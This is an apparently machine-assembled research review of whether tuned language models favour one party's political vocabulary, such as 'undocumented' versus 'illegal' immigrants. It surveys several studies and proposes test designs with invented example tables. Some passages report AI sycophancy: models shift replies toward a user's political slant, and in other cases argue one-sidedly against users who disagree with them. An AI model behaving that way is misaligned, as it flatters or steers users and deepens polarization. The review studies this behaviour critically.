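*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) found that all 20 of the conversational models it tested wrote more like Democratic members of Congress than like Republican ones. Six base models showed a much weaker tilt in the same direction. However, the result covers political phrases of every kind, and few of them are matched terms. It also doesn't show whether anyone approved the words, or who did. Anthropic's rule, the clearest that a developer has published, calls for neutral terms but gives no examples.

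### Written rules on political language

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Its one sentence on loaded terms says that, on political and social topics, Claude should by default "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible". Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, may change this default. The rule can affect vocabulary through training as well as instructions, because Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training and has Claude use it to construct synthetic training data. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

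Anthropic's rule about neutral terms is easier to apply to some pairs than to others. "Estate tax", the name in the tax code, is arguably the neutral term. For immigrants without legal status, the Associated Press rejected both of the usual terms in 2013, so a writer following the rule has to pick an authority first. A model may be making that choice in training, and its idea of "neutral", like its idea of "respectful", could differ from most people's.

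OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The 27 October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's test for political bias shows more concretely what language the company wants. According to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a repost of a news article, the test has about 500 questions, with five versions of each topic that range from neutral to emotionally charged. Another copy of the same article says OpenAI wants to prevent a model from acting as if it had political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional political language, or covering a contested topic from one side. OpenAI never defines "bias", according to the article. A model could avoid amplifying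 anyone's emotional language and still use one party's ordinary terms throughout.

In July 2025 the Trump administration signed an executive order that bars "woke" AI from federal contracts. Its two requirements, as quoted by Briefly, are "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". These can conflict over a single word. In 2012, for example, the Associated Press defended the phrase "illegal immigrant" as accurate. Whether someone sees using the phrase or avoiding it as ideological may depend on whether they accept that argument.

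Anthropic published its own test of political even-handedness in November 2025. Fortune (2025) listed neutral terminology among Anthropic's aims and reported scores of 94 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. These scores are a poor guide to terminology, because a model can argue equally well for and against a tax while calling it the "estate tax" both times. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic's training rewards answers the company considers neutral, and that such answers can include respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions". This phrase is more typical of conservatives, so training for neutrality can add one side's vocabulary as well as remove the other's.

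These documents all came out after the models in Rozado's study, the newest of which was released in 2024, so they can't explain the study's results. However, Anthropic already had an earlier constitution in 2023.

### Comparing models with members of Congress

Rozado adapted a method that economists had used in 2010 to measure the slant of newspapers. To find phrases that mark a speaker's party, Rozado first took remarks in the Congressional Record from 2010 to 2022, removed common words and parliamentary ones such as "chairman", and counted every pair of adjacent words. Rozado then used a chi-square statistic to pick out the pairs that one party used far more than the other. Some of these are peculiar to Congress, so Rozado kept only phrases among the 200,000 most common in a sample of New York Times articles, and dropped the 100 most common, which include many city names. That left 1,000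 phrases for each party. "Minimum wage" and "voting rights" are typical of Democrats, while "job creators" and "government spending" are typical of Republicans.

Each model then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, such as immigration and housing, and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures, including presidents, judges and journalists. That comes to 810 recommendations and 4,350 comments per model, so more than four-fifths of the texts were about public figures.

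To compare a model with a party, Rozado used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. Let $L$ be the shares of the 2,000 phrases in the model's text, so that they add up to one, and let $D$ and $R$ be the shares in Democrats' and Republicans' remarks. The distance to the Democrats is

$$\text{JSD}(L,D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(L\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(D\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(L+D),$$

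where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that the penalty in RLHF limits. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions that share no phrases. The model's score is

$$\text{JSD}(L,D) - \text{JSD}(L,R),$$

which is negative if the model is closer to the Democrats.

All 20 conversational models, including ones from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI, had negative scores. The base models also scored below zero, but by much less. For contrast, Rozado included two models further trained on politically skewed text. LeftwingGPT used many more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones.

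To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. The scores correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political leanings by AllSides, a company that classifies media from left to right. The phrase score is therefore a good measure of an outlet's overall slant. However, each data point was one outlet in one year, and outlets change little from year to year, so the several hundred data points amount to 48 largely independent cases.

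### Topics, rare phrases and incoherent text

An outlet's slant depends on both the subjects it covers and the terms it uses, and the phrase score combines the two. "Minimum wage" has no common Republican synonym, so an outlet that uses it often shows only a choice of subject. The same is true of "domestic violence", "national defense" and most of Rozado's other examples. "Illegal immigrants" and "job creators" are among the few with obvious alternatives.

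In this invented example, the score does not distinguish the two. Suppose the list had only four phrases, and each party used its own two phrases four times as often as the other party's. The first model below writes more about a Democratic topic but uses the two names for the tax equally often. The second writes about both topics equally but uses the Democratic name more often.

| | "gun violence" | "southern border" | "estate tax" | "death tax" | Score |
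|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% | |
| Republicans | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% | |
| Model that favours a topic | 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% | −0.14 |
| Model that favours a term | 25% | 25% | 40% | 10% | −0.14 |

Giving every model the same 27 policy topics reduces this problem, but a model asked about criminal justice can still write about either gun violence or border crime. The comments on public figures allow even more freedom, since "the most important facts" about a senator could be almost anything.

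Some of the tilt in vocabulary could come from the positions the models took. Rozado used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the policy recommendations, and it labelled those of every conversational model as mostly left-leaning. A model that recommends stricter gun laws will naturally write about "gun violence". Separating word choice from political position would require all the models to recommend the same policies.

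A score of zero may also not be neutral. Rozado suggests that Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English than Republicans' phrases, such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps". If so, a model that wrote ordinary English would score below zero. That would also explain why RightwingGPT moved so little, although another possible explanation is that LeftwingGPT's training was more extreme. This problem affects the comparison between tuned and base models less, because any lean in the phrase list applies to both.

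The base models' text was often incoherent or off the subject, and such text contains few of the 2,000 phrases. A distribution built from so few phrases is far from both parties' distributions, so the difference between the two distances is small whatever the model's preferences. Rozado acknowledges that tuning might have been entirely neutral and that the apparent increase might be an artefact of poor measurement in the base models. Giving the base models the first half of a policy article to continue, as Juzek and Ward did with abstracts, would probably produce text good enough to settle the question.

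Rozado's study is good evidence that tuned models released up to 2024 wrote about politics more like Democrats than Republicans. It is weaker evidence that tuning caused this, and it provides very little evidence about which term models choose when two terms refer to the same thing.

A study of matched terms could start from *Bridging Dictionary* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2024). It analysed 4.7 million tweets from each party's supporters during the 2020 election and selected 796 terms that both groups used fairly often, but with a clear difference in frequency or sentiment. Comparing sentiment catches words that both sides use with opposite feelings, which a frequency count would miss. The terms are not paired, so a researcher would have to find each one's rivals. The online version suggests alternatives written by GPT-3.5. A tuned model's suggestions could contain the preferences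 the researcher wants to measure, so people should choose the pairs.

### Political comments written with a model's help

Evidence from the discussion site Reddit suggests that conservatives who use tuned models to write comments do not start to sound more liberal, as they would if the models pushed everyone towards Democratic vocabulary. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied 6.9 million posts and comments in Reddit's largest political forum. They used phrases from the 2021 Congressional Record to score each comment's slant from −1 to 1, with negative scores for Democratic language.

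Wang and colleagues compared the three months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months before, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to allow for seasonal patterns. The slant of comments fell by 0.003 for liberal-leaning authors and rose by about 0.003 for conservative-leaning authors. These shifts are tiny relative to the full scale, but most comments score close to zero, so a shift of this size is enough to move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. Authors with no initial leaning moved left by about a tenth as much.

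The shift occurred mainly among people who seldom commented. After the launch, their comments also became longer and more predictable to a language model, which suggests they were using ChatGPT. To test other explanations, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false launch dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier, and found no similar polarization.

They attribute the change to sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with the user. Replies that a detector flagged as likely AI-assisted moved towards the slant of the post they answered. This shift made replies more partisan when the replier and the poster were on the same side, and more moderate when they were on opposite sides. Most people reply to their own side, so the language became more partisan overall.

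Repetition could be a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. The slant score measures phrases, so repeating a post's words can move a reply's score towards the post's. Someone who answers a post about "illegal immigrants" with "Most illegal immigrants pay taxes" has used a Republican phrase to make a Democratic argument. If tuned models repeat a post's terms more than people do, their scores would move closer to the posts' scores even if the replies didn't agree with the posts.

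The detector is the study's weakest part. Wang and colleagues treated the 30 per cent of comments with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted, but only three of the twelve months in their sample came after ChatGPT's launch. People must have written many of the flagged comments, perhaps people with a longer and more formal style. Wang and colleagues describe the label as probabilistic, but their sycophancy explanation depends on it, although their main result on polarization doesn't.

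The study is also observational, and it covers an early ChatGPT used by people who may have asked it to argue their side. An experiment could remove most of these doubts by asking a model to polish comments from both sides without changing their meaning, then counting how often it replaces one matched term with another. A model that favours "undocumented" would introduce the word into conservatives' comments more often than it introduced "illegal" into liberals' comments, while a sycophantic model would leave both sides' terms alone.

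### Moral vocabulary

Models from different developers also differ in the moral language they use. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used moral foundations theory to compare 21 models from six developers. The theory explains moral judgements by a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. American liberals tend to put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the concerns more equally.

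Kirgis had the models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. For example, a teenage boy laughs at an amputee on the subway, which violates care, or an employee jokes with competitors about the company's bad year, which violates loyalty. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. Larger and more capable models were generally further from the human ratings.

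The models could add a comment explaining each rating, and Kirgis analysed the words in these comments. For each concern, virtue words such as "care" and vice words such as "harm" together define a direction in a numerical map of word meanings. Words close to that direction raise the comment's score for the concern. On this measure, xAI's Grok models used the language of care and fairness less than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did.

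The models' words largely follow from their judgements here. A model that rates the boy's laughter as very wrong is likely to write more about harm, so its vocabulary adds little to what its rating already shows. Kirgis's results therefore show a difference in stance more than a choice between matched terms. They are still relevant to whose approval the words reflect, because they suggest that the developer matters.

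Kirgis's results don't show which stage of training is responsible, because the study tested no base models. Kirgis says only that the grouping by developer is consistent with an effect of SFT and RLHF. Differences in pretraining could also explain it, since Christian and colleagues traced word preferences back to base models. Kirgis also describes the results as preliminary because they rely on few scenes and a single human sample.

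### One party's language, or the newspapers'?

If better studies confirmed the tilt in matched terms, there would be two plausible explanations. Tuning might impose one political side's vocabulary, or it might move models towards the terms that newspapers, reference works and style guides already use.

The first evidence that tuning imposes these preferences is that every conversational model in Rozado's results leaned the same way, and more than the base models did. Rozado suggests this may happen without any deliberate plan, as annotators follow the norms of their culture or guess what their employers want. They would not need strong opinions either, because training with a weak penalty can turn a slight preference for "undocumented immigrant" into almost exclusive use of it.

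The case for convergence is that tuning encourages a model to write like a careful reference source, and such sources follow conventions about wording. For example, an American journalist of any party who followed Associated Press style after 2013 would have stopped writing "illegal immigrant". A model that learned the same habit would normally move towards the Democrats on Rozado's score, even if it never wrote "undocumented", because it would drop a Republican phrase without replacing it with another phrase on the list. So either explanation would predict Rozado's result.

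The two explanations can both be true. Rozado cites research that finds more left-leaning than right-leaning journalists in the United States and Britain. If that affects house style, a model that copies newspapers' conventions also copies their lean. Convergence would then explain how the model acquired the vocabulary, but a conservative reader would still have grounds to object to it. The cause matters for anyone who wants to change the result, because replacing the judges would help if their politics were responsible but would do little if the model had learned its terms from edited prose.

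Terms on which a party's usage differs from an authority's advice can show which of the two a tuned model is moving towards. "Estate tax" can't, since Democrats, the tax code and many newspapers all use it. The Associated Press's 2013 rule on immigrants is a better test. If tuning mainly increases the use of "undocumented immigrant", the model is moving towards Democratic usage or a guide like the Miami Herald's. If it mainly increases descriptions such as "people who entered the country illegally", the model is more likely moving towards the Associated Press's advice. Federal immigration law offers another test, because it calls a non-citizen an "alien", a word that many Democrats avoid. A model converging on official language would use "alien" more after tuning, at least when writing about the law. Terms for disability and addiction could provide more cases, with professional bodies as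 the authorities.

Researchers could also take newspaper articles from across the political range, have base and tuned models continue them, and compare the share of each matched term in the articles and in each model's continuations. If tuning causes convergence on general journalistic style, the tuned model should favour terms that left-leaning and right-leaning outlets share, and show no consistent lean where their terms differ. If tuning causes imposition, the model should use the left-leaning outlets' terms where the two differ, even when it is continuing an article from a right-leaning outlet.

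Neither comparison would show what effect the judges had. To find out, a developer could train two copies of one SFT model on the same pairs of answers, with Democrats choosing the better answer for one copy and Republicans for the other. If the two copies then used different terms for the same things, the judges' politics would be a cause. If both moved towards "estate tax" and away from "illegal immigrant", the cause would have to be something the two groups of judges shared or something in the answers they chose from.

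## Do the favoured words persist when a model argues the other side?

Tuned models will argue either side of most political questions on request, but it is unclear whether they also switch to that side's vocabulary. No known study counts matched terms in the arguments of base and tuned models. Existing research mostly measures the position a model takes, or its rhetoric as a whole.

A message by GPT-4 shows why position and vocabulary need separate measurements. *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) includes it as an example of text meant to change a reader's mind about illegal immigration. The message warns of damage to the rule of law, strain on public services and threats to national security, but it calls the people involved "undocumented immigrants", a term that opponents of immigration tend to avoid, and says that many become victims of trafficking.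 One message can't establish a habit, and there may have been a good reason for the term, since a writer trying to persuade a reader sympathetic to immigrants would avoid words that the reader dislikes.

### Taking the assigned side

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six tuned models 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and trust in AI. The researchers first established each model's own position by making it choose between two opposing statements. In a fresh conversation, they then asked it to give the strongest good-faith argument for one of the statements, in the first person.

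Two AI judges scored each argument from −4 to +4, according to which statement it supported and how strongly. Suppose that positive scores favour the model's own position. Let $x_1$ be the score when the model argues for that position and $x_2$ the score when it argues against it. Pradhan and colleagues calculated two quantities:

$$m = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2}.$$

The value $m$ measures how much the model's own position affects its answers, and $d$ measures how closely the answers follow the request. A model that scored +3.9 and −3.8 would have $m = 0.05$ and $d = 3.85$. Across all models and subjects, $d$ averaged 3.87 out of a possible 4, and $m$ was close to zero.

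The models' own positions reappeared when a user mentioned leaning towards one statement and asked for help thinking the question through. If the user leaned against the model's position, 46 per cent of replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly, compared with 16 per cent if the user agreed with the model. On public policy, the models differed widely in how much they followed the user. xAI's Grok 4.6 gave its own position ($m = 1.52$) about as much weight as the user's ($d = 1.41$), while Mistral's Ministral 14B mostly followed the user ($m = 0.30$, $d = 3.04$). The models responded even less to the user's view when the user had a real decision to make.

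None of these scores measures vocabulary, because the researchers told the judges to score only the substance of an argument and ignore its style. A model could have written "undocumented immigrants" in every argument for deportation and still received full marks. The researchers also wrote each pair of statements in the same tone, so the models had little reason to adopt a partisan style.

The experiment offers a way to look for traces of a model's own position in its words. For the three models with public weights, Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the model's position from its internal activity. It identified Ministral's position on public policy with 88 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 per cent, even though Ministral's replies almost always followed the user. The researchers then altered the activity to push each model away from its own position. This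 reversed two models' replies to requests for help with a decision, but changed almost nothing when the models were arguing an assigned side.

So a model's own position can be present inside it without affecting the stance of its argument, but it could still affect which of two terms the model chooses. Counting matched terms in these arguments, with and without the internal change, would be an easy way to check.

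### Consistent rhetoric

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring vocabulary. They matched 50 subjects associated with the left to 50 associated with the right, such as Barack Obama to Ronald Reagan, or labor unions to the Chamber of Commerce. They asked models to describe each subject in turn as good, bad, right and wrong, using five prompt templates, one of which began "Argue that". This produced 1,000 pairs of prompts.

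An AI judge compared the two replies in each pair, using a list of 38 techniques that can slant a text. Several concern word choice, including labels for an issue ("undocumented immigrant" or "illegal alien"), euphemisms for one side's actions, scare quotes around an opponent's terms, and loaded verbs, as when one side "noted" something and the other "claimed" it. The judge then scored each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.

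Higher scores mean more consistent treatment. The average score was 38.0% for GPT-5.5 and 20.9% for Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. On the "Argue that" prompts alone, they scored 43.0% and 20.2%. Some models' scores varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% when asked to argue but 18.0% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad the subject was.

Even the "Argue that" scores cannot show whether favoured words persist, because two opposite habits can both lower them. A model that used liberal terms for every subject would lose points for treating the two sides unequally. According to Phan and colleagues, a model that adopted whatever slant each prompt invited would also score poorly, because each reply would be manipulative in favour of the side it argued. Separate scores for each technique would help, but the judge gave only one score for all 38 techniques.

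The paired subjects also differ in fact, so some differences in wording may be justified. An accurate criticism of MSNBC need not resemble an accurate criticism of Fox News. Some subjects' names are partisan terms, such as "Pro-Life" and "Second Amendment Rights", and a model can hardly discuss those subjects without repeating the words. The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.5's replies scored 38.0 with GPT-5.5 as the judge, 26.8 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41.7 with Claude Opus 4.7.

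Phan and colleagues also developed a remedy, Political Consistency Training, which uses reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half ask a model how good or bad something is, and the reward depends on how helpful the reply is. The other half begin "Tell me about". For each of these, Gemini wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant, and a judge gave the highest reward for balance to replies midway between them.

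The training multiplies the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. A balanced, substantive reply earns 12 points, a balanced but evasive one earns 4, and a substantive reply with a strong slant earns 3. This discourages the model from avoiding the question to appear balanced. After training, Qwen's consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1. Instructions alone worked less well. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness raised Claude Opus 4.7's consistency from 39.3 to 50.8 but lowered its helpfulness from 64.3 to 52.4.

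Qwen's score on the "Argue that" prompts also rose, from 20.2 to 60.5, although no training prompt had that form. If part of the gain came from learning neutral terms, the remedy could itself give the model favoured words that persist whichever side it argues. The study does not show whether this happened. It also cannot show what earlier preference training did, because it started from the tuned version of Qwen, not the base model.

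Phan and colleagues checked whether four models could write convincingly for both sides when choosing one to write the slanted answers. A judge found a strong difference between the left and right versions in 94 to 99 per cent of pairs from Gemini, Claude and Grok, but in only 12 per cent of pairs from GPT-5.5. Most of these models can therefore change their framing when told to. If they keep one side's term in an ordinary argument, it is probably not because they are unable to change it, although the judge assessed emphasis, sources and tone, and did not count terms.

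### How the prompt's own words affect the answer

A counter-framing prompt tells a model to argue against the outlook a vocabulary expresses. The words the prompt uses to describe the position can change the answer. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten tuned models and ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms. For example, one version asked whether Britain should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other used "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

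The models' answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Changing the terms reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for three closed models. Reversals were more common when the models chose from fixed options than when they wrote up to 50 words. In the written answers from the seven open-weight models, the reversal rate was 9.8 per cent with the three AI judges combined, but ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent for individual judges.

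Part of the effect may be a reasonable response to different claims. Calling the war "unprovoked" is a claim about how it began, and a reader who accepts it has more reason to support Ukraine. The average effect was 0.28 points for immigration and 1.10 for the war in Gaza.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured the stance of the answers but did not count the terms in them. Their result still gives a second reason to keep contested terms out of the prompt, besides the risk that the model will copy them. In "argue that the government should deport illegal immigrants", the term "illegal immigrants" may make the model's argument more extreme, which could affect its choice of words.

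Supplying arguments in the prompt creates a similar problem. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, gave four models 62 political statements, with and without an argument for or against each one, and converted their answers to a scale from −2 to 2. Mistral's average answer was −0.28 with no argument, 0.79 with a supporting argument and −0.58 with an opposing one. Answers did not always move in the direction of the argument. Llama 3.2's average rose from −0.31 to 0.57 with supporting arguments, but it also rose to 0.07 when opposing arguments came in the same prompt. A researcher studying a model's vocabulary should therefore leave arguments out of the prompt.

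The prompts in some persuasion experiments supply both contested terms and arguments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to argue that "illegal immigrants" should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. The prompt also includes suggested rebuttals to common objections, and later requests stories about "undocumented students". A model arguing for this policy, which liberals tend to support, could use either term by copying it from the prompt.

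### Role-play and simulated debates

Several studies ask models to play partisans or politicians, but most measure something other than word choice. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) scored the attitudes of models playing Republicans and Democrats. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) classified simulated Reddit comments by sentiment and by whether they supported a candidate. In the first study, when two Republican characters debated illegal immigration without a neutral participant, one of them often took a neutral position. Such a character might use fewer Republican terms because it no longer holds the assigned view, so a test of vocabulary has to check first that the character still holds it.

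Other measures combine vocabulary with topic. *ParliaBench* (2025) converted generated parliamentary speeches into numerical representations of their meaning, then measured how close each one was to the average speech of its assigned party. A speech could score well by raising the party's favourite subjects, even if it used the other party's terms for them. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025) compared the claims taken for granted in real speeches by two French and two Italian politicians with those in ChatGPT's imitations. The imitations were more uniform than the originals, which suggests that a model can lose some of a speaker's individual style when imitating them.

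Some evidence suggests that adopting a political identity affects more than a model's conclusions. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) found that when a prompt gave older models a liberal or conservative identity, their justifications of moral judgements reflected the moral biases associated with that identity. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) looked at the internal representations of words. Under a liberal persona, words that the model placed closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (correlation 0.75), and under a conservative persona the same was true of words closer to "conservative" (0.79). These changes resembled differences between representations learned from liberal and conservative texts.

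These changes would make it easier for a model to adopt the other side's vocabulary, but they do not show that it does. A model might come to associate "death tax" with good arguments and still default to "estate tax". Rozado's RightwingGPT, which used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, is consistent with this, though an uneven phrase list could also explain the small difference.

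In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) tested whether an assigned viewpoint changes how a model frames a subject. They had three tuned models write encyclopedia articles from a neutral, a left-leaning and a conservative point of view. The topics included the American civil rights movement and Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, with ancient Babylon as a less controversial comparison. Researchers could count each side's terms in these articles, but the assigned viewpoint also affected the outlines and the links between articles, so the counts could differ because the subject matter did. Without base models for comparison, the counts could not show which word preferences came from tuning.

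### A direct test

A direct test would have a base model and its tuned version each argue for and against a policy, then compare how often they use paired terms such as "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal immigrant". The prompts could be opening lines of opinion columns, which both models can continue. One might begin, "The Senate should pass the bill that speeds up deportations," and another, "The Senate should pass the bill that creates a path to citizenship." Each line establishes a position without naming the people affected. The test would also need lines on other policies, so that the result does not depend on one bill.

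The researchers would first discard texts that abandoned the assigned side, and report how many there were for each model. They would then record only the first of the two terms in each remaining text, so that every text counts once. For each set of texts, the log-odds are

$$L = \log\frac{\text{texts with "undocumented"}}{\text{texts with "illegal"}}.$$

Let $T$ and $B$ stand for the tuned and base models, and let "cit" and "dep" mark arguments for citizenship and deportation. The effect of tuning on each side is

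$$S_{\text{cit}} = L_{T,\text{cit}} - L_{B,\text{cit}}, \qquad S_{\text{dep}} = L_{T,\text{dep}} - L_{B,\text{dep}}.$$

The difference of differences is $D = S_{\text{cit}} - S_{\text{dep}}$. It shows whether tuning changed word choice by the same factor on both sides.

The table gives invented results for three tuned models that share a base model. The percentages are the share of "undocumented" within the pair.

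| Model | For citizenship | For deportation | $S_{\text{cit}}$ | $S_{\text{dep}}$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 20% | | | |
| Tuned, prefers "undocumented" on both sides | 90% | 60% | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Tuned, prefers it only when arguing for citizenship | 90% | 20% | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Tuned, exaggerates each side's usual term | 90% | 4% | 1.79 | −1.79 | 3.58 |

All three tuned models favour "undocumented" to the same degree when they argue for citizenship, but only one keeps that preference when it argues for deportation. Another uses "illegal" even more than the base model when arguing for deportation, because tuning made it better at imitating partisans. Testing only the citizenship side would wrongly suggest that tuning had given all three models the same preference.

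The figures for the model whose preference persists are calculated from the odds of choosing "undocumented". When the models argue for citizenship, the base model's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the tuned model's are 90 to 10, or 9, which is six times as high. When they argue for deportation, the base model's odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the tuned model's are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which is also six times as high. The natural logarithm of six is 1.79, so both shifts are 1.79 and $D$ is zero.

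In percentage points, the share rises by 30 in one case and 40 in the other, so a researcher might conclude that the preference grew stronger when the model changed sides. Log-odds avoid this mistake because they measure the factor by which tuning multiplied the odds. The same factor produces a smaller rise in a share that is already high.

$D$ alone does not show whether the preference persists, because it would also be zero if tuning had no effect on word choice. The preference persists only if the shift on the deportation side, $S_{\text{dep}}$, is clearly positive.

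With 500 usable texts in each of the four sets, the standard error of $S_{\text{dep}}$ would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{300}+\frac{1}{200}} \approx 0.14,$$

which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 1.5 to 2.1. That is strong evidence of persistence. The interval for $D$ would be wider, from about −0.44 to 0.44, because it includes the uncertainty in all four sets. The effect of tuning could still be about one and a half times as strong on one side as on the other. If many texts came from the same few opening lines, both intervals would be too narrow, and the researchers should resample whole opening lines.

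Columns by real advocates of each policy would be a useful comparison. If people who argue for deportation also write "undocumented" 60 per cent of the time, the tuned model has learned to write as they do, even though it has moved away from its base model. Newspaper columns may reflect the publication's house style as well as the writer's preference, so unedited speeches would be worth including.

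### Other reasons for a word to stay

Writers sometimes use an opponent's term to attack it, as in "They call these people undocumented, as if they had lost their papers." *When People are Floods* (2025), a study of metaphors, had a similar problem. It scored posts about immigration for comparisons between immigrants and animals, and one high-scoring post came from a liberal who was accusing others of hunting and caging immigrants "like animals".

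Suppose that 100 of the tuned model's 300 uses of "undocumented" in the deportation texts were attacks on the term, and that the base model's texts contained no such attacks. Removing them would leave 200 texts for each word in the pair, and $S_{\text{dep}}$ would fall from 1.79 to 1.39, a weaker preference but still present. People should therefore label each use as the writer's own or an opponent's, without knowing which model wrote the text.

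Tuned models also tend to present the other side's case without being asked. On a benchmark of one-sided requests that Phan and colleagues used, the models added caveats or counterarguments in 27 to 43 per cent of replies. A column arguing for deportation might explain why some people favour citizenship, and reasonably use the other side's term there. Counting only the passages that support the assigned position would remove most of these cases.

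Copying from the prompt requires a different solution, because some positions are hard to describe without a contested term. Researchers could use one term in half of the prompts and the other in the rest. Suppose that, because tuned models learn to follow instructions closely, a term in the prompt triples its odds in the tuned model's text but only doubles them in the base model's. $S_{\text{dep}}$ would appear to be 1.39 if the deportation prompts all said "illegal" and 2.20 if they all said "undocumented". Averaging the two cancels the copying effects and gives the correct value, 1.79. The effects would not cancel exactly if the model copied one term more readily than the other, so some prompts should still use neither term.

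Models also replace words for reasons unrelated to the argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that a Claude model revising people's argumentative essays changed much more of the vocabulary than human revisers did. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that language models sharply reduced the use of swear words, pronouns and words related to death when they rewrote text. A model that generally avoids the word "death" would write "estate tax" more often than "death tax" whichever side it argued. Checking whether phrases such as "death rate" and "death penalty" also became rarer would help to distinguish this habit from a preference about tax.

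Persuasion is harder to rule out, because neutral words are often good strategy. Someone who wants undecided voters to support deportation may avoid "illegal immigrants" so as not to seem hostile. Pradhan and colleagues asked for the strongest good-faith argument, which could encourage the same restraint. Word counts alone cannot distinguish this strategy from a trained preference, but researchers could also vary the audience, asking the models for one speech to committed supporters of deportation, another to undecided voters and a third to opponents. If the tuned model used "undocumented" only in the speeches to undecided voters and opponents, strategy would be a good explanation. If it also used the term in the speech to committed supporters, and did so much more than its base model, strategy would explain little of the difference.

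## What happens when the approved term changes?

A tuned model can also keep using a term after the people who recommended it have replaced it. Approved terms for disability, illness and ethnicity change over the decades, while a model's training text and preference data stop at fixed dates. Models should therefore fall behind current usage, but no known study has tracked a term's adoption and replacement across successive versions of a model. Existing studies cover changes in human writing, models' ability to recognise sensitive terms, and the terms models use at one point in time.

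### The euphemism cycle

A euphemism is a mild expression used in place of a harsher one, such as "passed away" for "died". A dysphemism is a deliberately harsh expression, such as "croaked". In the euphemism cycle, a polite term takes on the stigma of what it names, people replace it, and the replacement becomes stigmatized too. Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* entry traces the phrase "euphemism cycle" to Sharon Henderson Taylor, who wrote about terms for low intelligence in 1974. Taylor observed that worn-out euphemisms sometimes become slang insults.

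The process is better known as the euphemism treadmill, a name the psychologist Steven Pinker used in *The Game of the Name* (1994). Pinker argued that people's attitudes to a concept colour its name, and that a new name does not improve those attitudes. As evidence, he pointed to terms such as "people of color" and "colored people", which mean almost the same thing, so their literal meaning can hardly explain why the first is polite and the second offensive.

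Terms for intellectual disability have been replaced repeatedly. *Ableist Language and the Euphemism Treadmill* (Stollznow, 2020) dates "idiot" to the fourteenth century and "imbecile" to the sixteenth. Doctors later used both, along with the newer "moron", to classify levels of intelligence. "Mentally handicapped" replaced them and had negative connotations by the 1960s. "Mental retardation" entered medical use in the mid-twentieth century, and "retarded" became an insult almost immediately. "Special" was meant to sound positive, but many people came to find it patronising. Doctors now use the term "intellectual disability". Some of the older words survive in fixed phrases, such as "Special Olympics" and "handicapped parking".

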